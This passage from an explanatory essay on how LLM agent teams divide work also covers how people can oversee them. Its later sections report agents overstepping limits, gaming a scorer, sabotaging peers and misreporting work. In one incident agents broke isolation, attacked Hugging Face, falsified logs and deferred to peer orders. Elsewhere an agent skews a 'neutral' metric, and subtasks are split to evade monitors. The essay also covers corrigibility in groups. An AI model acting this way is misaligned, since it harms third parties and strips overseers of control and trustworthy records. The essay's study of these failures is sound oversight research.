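means that a midfielder must commit to mission m2 whenever the plan is running. The goalkeeper has permission to start the plan, which then obliges the others to join in. In a simpler example from the Moise project, backs may take on their mission, while midfielders and attackers must take on theirs.

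Hübner and colleagues argue that a team benefits from both roles and plans. Agents with only plans have no guidance when no plan fits the situation, while agents with only roles must work out a new plan every time they act together. For the recipe program, a designer could create a "format keeper" role with authority over the storage format, and a goal tree in which the agents agree on the format before writing search or the shopping list. This would have prevented the clash between those two features, provided the designer knew that both depended on the format.

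In MOISE+, agents decide which roles to adopt, and no command creates an agent for a role. MOISE+ does not specify whether agents will then obey the rules. People can therefore define a group's roles while the agents choose which ones to adopt. In many language model systems, the agents do not make that choice either.

### Software companies in miniature

ChatDev (2023) imitated a software company. Its agents played a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, and they took each project through design, coding and testing in a fixed order, mostly by talking in pairs. MetaGPT (2023) had a product manager, an architect, a project manager and engineers, who passed one another standard documents such as requirements lists and system designs. Both systems specified roles and a working order, as MOISE+ does, but they expressed many of the duties only as sentences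 in a prompt.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined how such teams go wrong. They studied seven systems, including these two, on more than 200 tasks with the help of six expert annotators. They distinguished 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Approximate share of failures | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | a little over 40% | repeating finished steps (16%), ignoring the task's requirements (11%), not recognizing when to stop (11%) |
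| Misalignment between agents | about a third | acting against one's own stated reasoning (13%), drifting off the task (7%) |
| Checking the result | a little over a fifth | stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly (6–9% each) |

Agents stepping outside their roles accounted for no more than about 1.5% of the failures that annotators recorded. In one example, ChatDev's product officer made decisions that belonged to the chief executive. The percentage is a share of recorded failures, so it doesn't measure how often tasks failed.

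Cemri and colleagues then tried two repairs to ChatDev. In the first, they rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and the number of working programs rose from 8 to 11 out of 32. In the second, they changed the workflow so that work went back for revision until the technology officer confirmed that it satisfied the reviewers, and the number rose to 13. With so few tasks, chance could account for much of either gain. On a standard set of short programming problems, where ChatDev already solved 89.6%, the repairs added only one or two percentage points.

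The new role descriptions targeted junior agents that closed a discussion too early but couldn't add a check that the process lacked. For example, ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program that ran but didn't follow the rules of chess. Rewording the reviewer's role doesn't guarantee that anyone will test the program by playing a game. With the new descriptions, 21 of the 32 tasks still failed.

A second repair test compared adding roles with improving the prompt in a system that solves school mathematics problems. With GPT-4, dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised accuracy from 84.8% to 85.5%, while a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer raised it to 89.8%. With GPT-4o, either change brought accuracy to about 89%. Role prompts also made little difference to Anthropic's game-building groups.

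### Coordinators in current products

Current products tend to give agents a position in a hierarchy instead of a job title. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, a main agent writes most of the code itself and sends out subagents to search a large codebase or investigate separate questions (*Multi-agent coordination patterns*, 2026). Each subagent has its own context, returns a short summary and then stops, so its role lasts for one task. In another arrangement, which Anthropic calls an agent team, workers claim tasks from a shared queue and keep their context from one task to the next, so they can get better at a certain kind of work.

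Anthropic advises developers to divide work by the information each agent needs rather than by the type of work. For the recipe program, this would give one agent both the storage format and the code that reads it. A split like MetaGPT's would give design, coding and testing to different agents, and each would have to learn the format separately.

The drawback of a coordinator is that everything has to go through it. If the subagent working on search finds something that affects the shopping list, the coordinator must recognize the connection and pass the information on. After several handovers, important details often disappear from the summaries. Anthropic still recommends starting with a coordinator and subagents for most purposes, though this advice comes from practice and has no measurements to support it. Anthropic also warns that a verifier with no specific criteria will approve almost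 anything, which fits what happened to ChatDev's chess program.

### Four ways to settle who does what

Victoria Dochkina's case against fixed roles in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* rests on more than 25,000 runs with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The experiment compared four main protocols:

- **Coordinator:** One agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role. The others then work in parallel.
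- **Turn-taking:** Agents act in a fixed order. Each sees the finished work of all the agents before it, then picks its own role or decides to sit out.
- **Broadcast:** All the agents announce the roles they intend to take. They read one another's announcements and make their final choices at the same time.
- **Simultaneous choice:** All the agents choose at once. They have a record of who did what on earlier tasks, but can't see what the others are choosing now.

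The tasks were invented business problems. One type required a plan with several phases, such as moving a company to a stricter security system. A harder type involved conflicting interests, such as those of a chief executive, a finance chief and the legal department. A separate language model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Dochkina divided the total by 16, so the quality score could range from 0.25 to 1.

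A pilot with eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini, on both of these types of task, produced large differences:

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What agents see before they act | Model calls for N agents | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | each agent | finished work | N | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | one agent | their assignments | N + 1 | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | each agent | announced intentions | 2N | 0.510 |
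| Simultaneous choice | each agent | roles on earlier tasks | N | 0.503 |

Dochkina then compared the top two protocols with groups of 16 agents on the multi-phase tasks. Turn-taking scored 12 to 14% higher with all three models: 0.875 against 0.767 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.829 against 0.738 for DeepSeek v3.2, and 0.800 against 0.713 for GLM-5.

Agents that chose roles at the same time often duplicated them, much like the ten agents that picked tasks at random. Announcing their intentions hardly helped, because agents could change their minds afterward.

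Dochkina compares turn-taking to a sports draft, in which each team knows every earlier pick and can look for what is still missing. Agents also sat out when they had little to add. In one typical experiment with turn-taking, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing had chosen to sit out. Under the coordinator, all 60 idle agents had been told to.

### More freedom or more information?

These results support turn-taking more clearly than they support self-chosen roles. Agents chose their own roles under three of the four protocols, and two of those three did much worse than the coordinator. Turn-taking was the only protocol that let agents see finished work from the current task. The last of eight agents could read seven contributions, fill gaps and correct mistakes, while the coordinator's workers saw only their assignments. A cleaner test would keep the turns but assign roles in advance,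 or let the coordinator read the work so far before assigning each new role.

A smaller comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of letting agents choose their roles. In groups of eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. The difference of 0.02 is about a third of a point out of 16. GLM-5 scored lower with chosen roles (0.519) than with fixed roles (0.574).

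Yet GLM-5 gained 12% from turn-taking, where agents also choose their own roles. If free choice by itself lowers GLM-5's score, the gain probably came from agents working in order and seeing each other's work. Dochkina concludes that GLM-5 falls below a threshold of ability that self-organization requires, but also counts it among the strong models that benefit from turn-taking. Two models whose scores moved in opposite directions are too few to locate a threshold.

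Dochkina reports that groups of eight agents invented 5,006 unique roles, but this is a count of distinct names. "Security reviewer" and "security auditor" would count as two roles even if the agents did the same work. Groups of 64 agents produced 5,010 names and used 54% of them only once, so agents couldn't rely on those names to predict what another agent would do next time.

The paper also says that the choice of protocol "explains 44% of quality variation". The 44% is actually the gap between the best and worst protocols' average scores in the pilot (0.724/0.503 ≈ 1.44). The share of variation explained also depends on how widely scores spread within each protocol. If every group scored its protocol's average, the protocol would explain all the variation, and the gap would still be 44%. The paper compares the 44% with a difference of about 14% between models. But in another of its experiments,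 with more rigid structures, the best model scored 174% higher than the worst, so model choice can matter far more than protocol.

We also can't tell how well the scores would carry over to real work. A language model may prefer longer answers, as Dochkina acknowledges, and turn-taking lets every agent add to what is already there. The tasks were also synthetic, and a written plan can read well even when its ideas conflict, so a high score doesn't show that agents would avoid conflicts that break a working product, such as incompatible storage formats in the recipe program.

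When agents work in sequence, later agents may trust earlier work too readily. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier agents had found substantial evidence. Conversation didn't reliably prevent such errors. In another case from that study, agents that criticized one another's views abandoned a correct minority view.

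### Results by type of task

Kim and colleagues, whose budget-matched comparison found large gains on some tasks and large losses on others, did not test self-chosen roles. They tested four kinds of group. In the first, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinator directed the other agents and checked their work. In the third, peers debated until they agreed. The paper calls this design "decentralized", though the agents' roles were not self-chosen. The fourth, a hybrid, combined a coordinator with some conversation between workers.

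The table shows how three of the group designs changed success relative to the single agent:

| Task | Single agent's success | Separate agents | Coordinator | Peer debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software issues | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

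The type of task affected success rates much more than whether the agents had a coordinator. Groups with a coordinator did slightly better than groups of peers on financial analysis and software issues, and peers did better on three other sets of tasks. On average across six sets, including one on computer administration, peers succeeded 47.7% of the time, single agents 46.6% and groups with a coordinator 46.3%.

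The researchers explain the extremes with examples. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. Most of the gain came from examining more material, since even agents that never communicated did 57% better than one agent. In the planning game, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and made the wall. The group gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent, and only the third agent did necessary work.

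Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debating peers and 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are easy to misread. They estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that groups failed 17 times as often. Single agents already failed 53.4% of tasks, so the failure rate couldn't even have doubled. Separate agents failed 63.0% of tasks, which is

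63.0 / 53.4 ≈ 1.18

times as many. In the study's statistical model, the larger measure didn't significantly predict success once other features of the groups were included.

Adding more structure could also make coordination worse. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, was 1.8% under a coordinator and 3.2% among debating peers, but 12.4% in hybrid groups that combined a coordinator with conversation between workers. Hybrid groups also needed 44 turns on average, compared with 28 for groups with a coordinator and 7 for a single agent.

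### Cursor's path to planners and workers

All of these tasks were small enough for one agent to attempt. Cursor set its agents the much larger task of building a web browser from scratch (Fortune, 2026). Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor began without detailed planning because the right division of work wasn't yet obvious. Agents had equal status and chose their tasks through a shared file.

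Locks on the file caused so much waiting that 20 agents got about as much done as one to three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had updated it in the meantime. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. In the first, Cursor gave agents separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor made sure workers carried it out, and a judge decided whether to do another round. This solved many of the problems, but the slowest worker held up each round, and the plan couldn't adapt to new discoveries.

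Cursor next dropped the separate planner and the judge and let the executor plan continuously. The executor had to plan, explore, hand out tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project complete too early. Cursor concluded that the executor had too many roles at once.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Workers pick up tasks, complete them in their own copies of the code and report back to the planner that requested the work, including any concerns or departures from the instructions. The planner and worker roles are assigned, but planners don't assign tasks to particular workers. Unlike a manager in Contract Net, a planner doesn't know which worker takes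 a task.

Cursor's system ran for a week and reached about 1,000 code changes an hour. Cursor achieved this partly by removing structure. An "integrator" that checked and merged everybody's work became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, so Cursor removed it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the agents, because many of them tried to fix the same small mistake and got in one another's way. Cursor instead accepted a low, steady rate of errors and recommends a cleanup before release.

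This is a detailed account of engineering experience, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because Cursor also changed models, prompts and the instructions for the browser along the way. Equal peers did handle a large project in Carlini's compiler experiment, but there the failing tests already divided much of the work into separate tasks. The browser agents had to decide how to divide the project, and nobody does that if every agent takes the next small, safe task.

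### Dependency, model strength and cost

A coordinator is most useful when a task has several substantial parts that agents can work on separately, and somebody has to identify those parts or combine the results. When the parts are already clear, as with a list of failing tests, agents can claim them without a coordinator. A single agent is usually better when each step depends closely on the one before. If the job is too long for one agent, taking turns at least lets each agent build on finished work. Pairs of coding agents also did better when they took turns editing shared code.

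Large projects often contain both kinds of work. On the recipe program, one agent could choose the storage format first, and others could then build search, printing and the shopping list in parallel. A planner that keeps receiving reports can reassign work if it learns of a dependency late.

Limited evidence suggests that model strength affects how much freedom agents can use. In Dochkina's direct comparison, fixed roles helped GLM-5 and slightly hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6. Studies also disagree about where a group should put its strongest model. On web browsing, Kim and colleagues found that groups with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than groups with the reverse. Among Claude models, the group with a weak coordinator and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for a group in which every agent was strong. Cursor, however, chose its planning model carefully and found GPT-5.2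 better at planning than a model trained specifically for coding. These results may differ because deciding how to build a browser requires much more judgment than handing out web searches.

Larger groups don't necessarily do better under either arrangement. In Dochkina's experiments, groups with fixed roles scored 0.954 with eight agents and 0.949 with 64. On simple tasks, groups that organized themselves scored 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, though the larger groups cost 4.6 times as much and about 45% of their agents sat out. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that structured teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents. Total token use, which the user pays for, kept rising beyond that size.

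Turn-taking is also slow. If each turn takes five minutes, 16 agents need 80 minutes, while a coordinator and 15 workers acting in parallel need about 10. Reading adds to the cost, because each agent looks at everything that came before. With N agents, that makes

N(N − 1) / 2

finished contributions to read, or 120 for 16 agents and 2,016 for 64. Dochkina suggests letting agents work in batches, with each batch reading what the earlier ones produced. Four batches of four would cut the 80 minutes to 20. But agents in the same batch would have to choose without seeing one another's work, so they could again pick the same part.

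## Whether people can oversee the result

Assigned roles may be worth having even if they add little to a group's output, because they help people supervise the work. An owner who has put one agent in charge of the recipe program's storage format knows which agent's work to check when old recipes stop opening. If the agents had divided the work themselves, the owner would first have to find out which of them had worked on the format.

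### From assignment to correction

Spelled out, the argument for explicit assignment has four premises:

1. Assignment gives each agent a stated part, and so a standard for judging its work.
2. People can see when an agent departs from its part.
3. Such departures lead people to the source of a fault.
4. Once people know the source, they can correct it.

An agent's stated role is a useful standard for judging its work only if it describes what the agent is supposed to do. The owner can't tell from the label "backend engineer" whether that agent should have changed the storage format. Role names that agents invent for themselves can be even less useful, because they often change from task to task, as they did in Dochkina's experiments. A person can check an agent's work against an instruction such as "make search work with the current format, and ask before changing it", whether or not the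 agent has a job title.

Looking for agents that depart from their roles also misses many faults. When the shopping-list agent changed the format and broke search, both agents were following instructions. Cemri and colleagues likewise traced very few failures to agents stepping outside their roles.

A group of agents can do serious harm while each member does only its assigned part. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave these to other Claude agents. The harm came from how the subtasks fit together, so assigning them explicitly helped the campaign get past monitoring that looked at each one separately.

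Supporters of looser groups can reply that people need a record of who is doing what, and that assigned roles aren't the only way to get one. The agents that built Carlini's compiler chose their own tasks, but their claim files show who was working on what. Readable messages can also provide this record, as can public commitments of the kind Singh proposed. If an agent writes "I'm taking search", the owner can hold it to that.

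This reply seems right but incomplete, because a standard that an agent writes for itself can tell people what the agent is doing but not whether it should be doing it. The record also has to match the work, and some agents in CooperBench reported changes as finished when the merged code didn't contain them.

### Finding the agent and the step

Automatic methods often fail to identify the source of a failure, even with a full record of the run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs of failed runs from 127 groups of language model agents. People marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The responsible step was the earliest one that, if done correctly, would have made the run succeed. The best automatic methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

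Most of the agents in these groups had named specialties, but their faults were still hard to trace. An error may do no visible damage until much later, which makes it hard to find the step where it occurred. In the recipe program, search might fail an hour after another agent changed the format, and the log would show the search agent struggling with code that used to work.

Newer models are probably better at this, and Hao and colleagues found that the method of analysis also matters. A much larger test of tracing followed an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

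### About 1,200 agents that should have worked alone

OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work on its own task without contact with the others. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

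Each of these agents was explicitly assigned to solve its own task alone. Nobody assigned parts in the joint effort, so the agents organized themselves. They had a reason to cooperate, because many of the tasks were impossible and the agents were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that set.

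The board began when one agent asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After about ten hours, a new agent arrived with the same task as the first agent and a much larger budget, and the first agent gave the newcomer its notes. The newcomer complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and started assigning work. It put some agents in charge of lines of research and had others recruit agents that were near the end of their budgets. The recruiters persuaded these agents to run experiments that could keep them from finishing their own tasks. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others.

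So the group began without a coordinator and soon had several. METR says this agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* gives the number as 196, across six workstreams. If both figures are right, the agents issued roughly 2,000 assignments in that time, most of them from other agents. The attack on Hugging Face had other coordinators.

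METR gives no rate of compliance, so it is less clear how many agents did as they were told. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received assignments from the main coordinator, directly or through others, though they may not have carried them out. With a sample this small, the true share that received assignments could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. METR also had an AI model list the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hours. The model listed an assignment or a division of labor as a reason for 25 of them, and wanting information about the scorer or access to it for 97, so most seem to have joined without being told to.

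Nobody has counted how many agents objected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that called the activity unethical and declined to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it, so at most about 50 did not, whether or not they objected. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

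### How well the agents organized themselves

The agents developed their own rules for shared resources, using words such as "owner", "HOLD" and "VETO". The rules sometimes worked well. In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared, and so did the agent that owned it. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was allowed to write the file. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Tambe's helicopter pilots needed hand-written rules to take over a missing teammate's role.

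A veto stopped one agent from emailing the owner of a private dataset after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. But another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead, and some agents ignored requests to pause.

METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Some of the group's experiments needed one agent to sacrifice its task and others to read the result. Even so, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the days that METR studied, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents were trying to fool the scorer because they had read that it would check how they got their answers, but OpenAI's version made no such check, and many agents already had an answer that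 would have passed.

### Who could have noticed

Any message the agents sent was a breach of their assignments, but OpenAI still didn't act in time. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) says that an alert on June 27 led staff to an earlier message board of the same kind. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July OpenAI replaced the affected software, which happened to erase that board before the leaders of the response understood what it was. Agents in the next round of tests built another board.

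OpenAI also has monitors, AI models that read other models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Assignment had provided a clear standard, but that is of little use if nobody checks what the agents are doing against it, or if people see the agents depart from it and let them continue.

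Tracing messages after the fact went better. METR drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for their origin. The agents found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and the likely agent, but not the action, in six more. This depended on having nearly all the records, about 1,300 transcripts. When the investigators had only about 285, OpenAI could trace 25% of some 300 messages about the attack. Finding the author of a message is easier than finding the decision that caused a failure, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

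The message board is a good test of whether messages can replace assigned roles as a record. Outsiders used it to reconstruct much of what had happened, including who coordinated whom. But the messages were strings of abbreviations that the investigators found hard to understand without context. The work took six days on site and about $400,000 worth of computing. AI agents did most of the reading, and some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR can't rule out that the model misled the investigators.

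The record wasn't fully trustworthy either. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. Agents could also post on the board under each other's names, and one did so by accident, setting off an action that nobody had intended. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and 19 of them had signed 429 messages by the end of July 13, but at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

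All of this assumes that agents leave messages people can read. If agents coordinated without messages, Riedl's measure of synergy might detect the coordination from their behavior, though Riedl developed the measure on a guessing game.

### Trained to take orders from other agents

OpenAI trains some of its models to start subagents, hand them tasks and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of this training. Agents had learned that working with other agents is useful, and in rare cases they improvised ways to do it when the tool was missing. OpenAI later reviewed one training run behind the main model and found that serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common as training went on.

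Anderson reports that OpenAI also thinks subagent training did much to make the agents defer to one another. In an example from OpenAI's own account, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If this view is right, explicit assignment may not keep agents under control, because agents that learn to accept assignments from other agents may accept them from agents that have no authority to give them.

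There is little evidence for this explanation, however. OpenAI doesn't report comparing the model with a similar one that had no subagent training, and METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, but Anderson says only that Anthropic is probably doing similar training. It is also uncertain how much the agents influenced one another. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. One agent reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", but it may have cited its peers mainly to justify cheating it was already inclined to do.

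The case is also unusual because about 95% of the agents ran on a single research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and they worked without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its products. In a later test, adding the production harness and system prompt cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. METR studied only part of the episode, and OpenAI could redact METR's report, though METR says no redaction affected its main conclusions.

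### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the July incident, agents abandoned their assignments to help one another, but agents can also cause trouble by sticking to their assignments. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by giving three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

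All three agents had clear, explicit assignments, but no more than one of these could succeed. The agents of every model tested soon assumed that somebody was deliberately getting in their way, and they began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | one agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | all but one agent gave up and refused to go on |
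| Truce | all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | the conflict was still going when time ran out |

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents realized that the others were following instructions of their own, apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

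The 98% figure measures how the runs ended, not how the agents behaved along the way. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent won by force and later restored the others' access. Anthropic notes that these models often managed to lock the others out before reaching a productive resolution. In a real project, a lockout might do damage before the agents resolve the conflict.

A truce can also bypass the users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to measure how fast the program ran in each language and let the winning agent keep it. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions.

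The agents coordinated impressively by finding a rule, applying it and ending their fight, as a good convention would have them do. But they dropped two of the three instructions through a procedure they devised themselves, and one agent had tried to skew it. The users may not have cared about speed. One might have wanted TypeScript because it was the only language the staff could read. Anthropic counts such a contest as a truce, just like a run in which the agents stop and ask a person, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often the agents left the decision to people.

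### When agents that would wait stop waiting

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people stop or correct it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of corrigible agents is not necessarily corrigible.

They start from a 2017 model with a single agent. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off. It doesn't know the action's value u to the person. Suppose that u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a person who judges correctly will approve the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general,

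E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

so an uncertain agent never loses by waiting for a person who makes no mistakes.

People do make mistakes, which makes waiting less attractive. If the agent's estimate of u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is, the agent will wait only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 2, so an agent will wait if it expects a benefit of 1 but go ahead without asking if it expects 3. An agent also defers less when it is less uncertain about its own judgment.

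Now add a second agent. In the paper's example, two countries each have an AI system that can respond to a cyberattack. The cells show the payoff to the first system and then to the second:

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each system is corrigible by itself, because when the other is off it gets 5 from waiting and 4 from acting. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither has a reason to change. But if one acts, the other gets 3 from acting and only 2 from waiting, so both acting is also stable, even though both systems would be better off if both waited.

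Each system's better choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the first system thinks the second will act with probability q, then acting is worth 3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q to the first, and waiting is worth 2q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 4q. Waiting is better as long as q is below two thirds, so with these payoffs a system must be quite suspicious of the other before it stops asking for permission. A larger penalty for being the only one to wait would lower that threshold.

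Agrawal and colleagues use a strict definition that counts a group as incorrigible if it has any stable outcome in which some agent prefers not to wait, even if the agents might never reach it. They also invented the payoffs to illustrate the point. When all the agents share the same payoffs, know them exactly and trust the person to choose perfectly, waiting is never the worse choice. The result therefore doesn't show how often groups will escape control, but it does mean that testing agents one at a time can't establish that a group of them will accept correction.

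Anthropic's three agents were in a somewhat similar position. If one stopped to ask its user a question while the other two kept working, they would probably overwrite its work.

### What to build, and what it costs

Developers who want to oversee a group of agents should write down what each agent may change and whom it must ask, and worry less about its title. They should also compare the assignments before the work starts, which would have revealed that three agents were about to rewrite one program in three languages. But somebody has to know which parts of the work depend on one another, and people often find this out only after the work starts. If the agents serve different users, somebody must also be able to see all the users' instructions, which the users may want to keep private.

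A record of messages, actions and changes helps people oversee agents with or without roles, provided that it is nearly complete and the agents can't alter it. Reading it is expensive, as METR's bill shows. Requiring agents to write in plain language and fill in fixed fields for the author, task and reason would make it cheaper to read, but they would use more tokens on every message.

Someone also has to review the record while there is time to act, checking the group's work as a whole as well as each agent's share. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and testing of tool-using models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring uses computing power, and the pauses will sometimes stop harmless work. Anderson recommends monitors from a different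 model family, because copies of one model may go wrong together. He also warns that if training rewards bad behavior and penalizes only what a monitor catches, models may learn to hide that behavior.

A pause should apply to the whole group at once. In the example with two countries, each system risks being the only one to wait, and a shared stop removes that risk. It also idles every agent, including those whose work is unrelated to the problem. If the agents belong to different organizations, those organizations would need to agree on who may call a stop.

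People should make some decisions, especially whether to drop a user's instruction. Agents could propose and run a contest, as long as the users choose the criteria and accept the result. If a person takes half an hour to answer, three waiting agents lose an hour and a half of work between them. Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is starting to reward models for recognizing a broken task and either stopping or asking for clarification, though such models may sometimes abandon a task that is hard but possible.

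Developers can also limit whose orders an agent accepts. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, but agents that trust their peers less may also cooperate less. In CooperBench, agents already failed because they ignored accurate information from their partners. Training agents to resist others can also have unexpected effects. Anderson reports that Claude models began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business. Anthropic blamed training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared in Opus 4.8, which did not receive that training.

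The strictest option is to keep agents apart, as OpenAI had intended. On tasks that don't require cooperation, this prevents bad ideas from spreading and makes any contact a clear sign of trouble. But it also rules out useful sharing, such as the forum where Anthropic's agents reviewed one another's security findings. The separation also needs stronger enforcement than an instruction, which would have worked in the July incident only if the agents had obeyed it.
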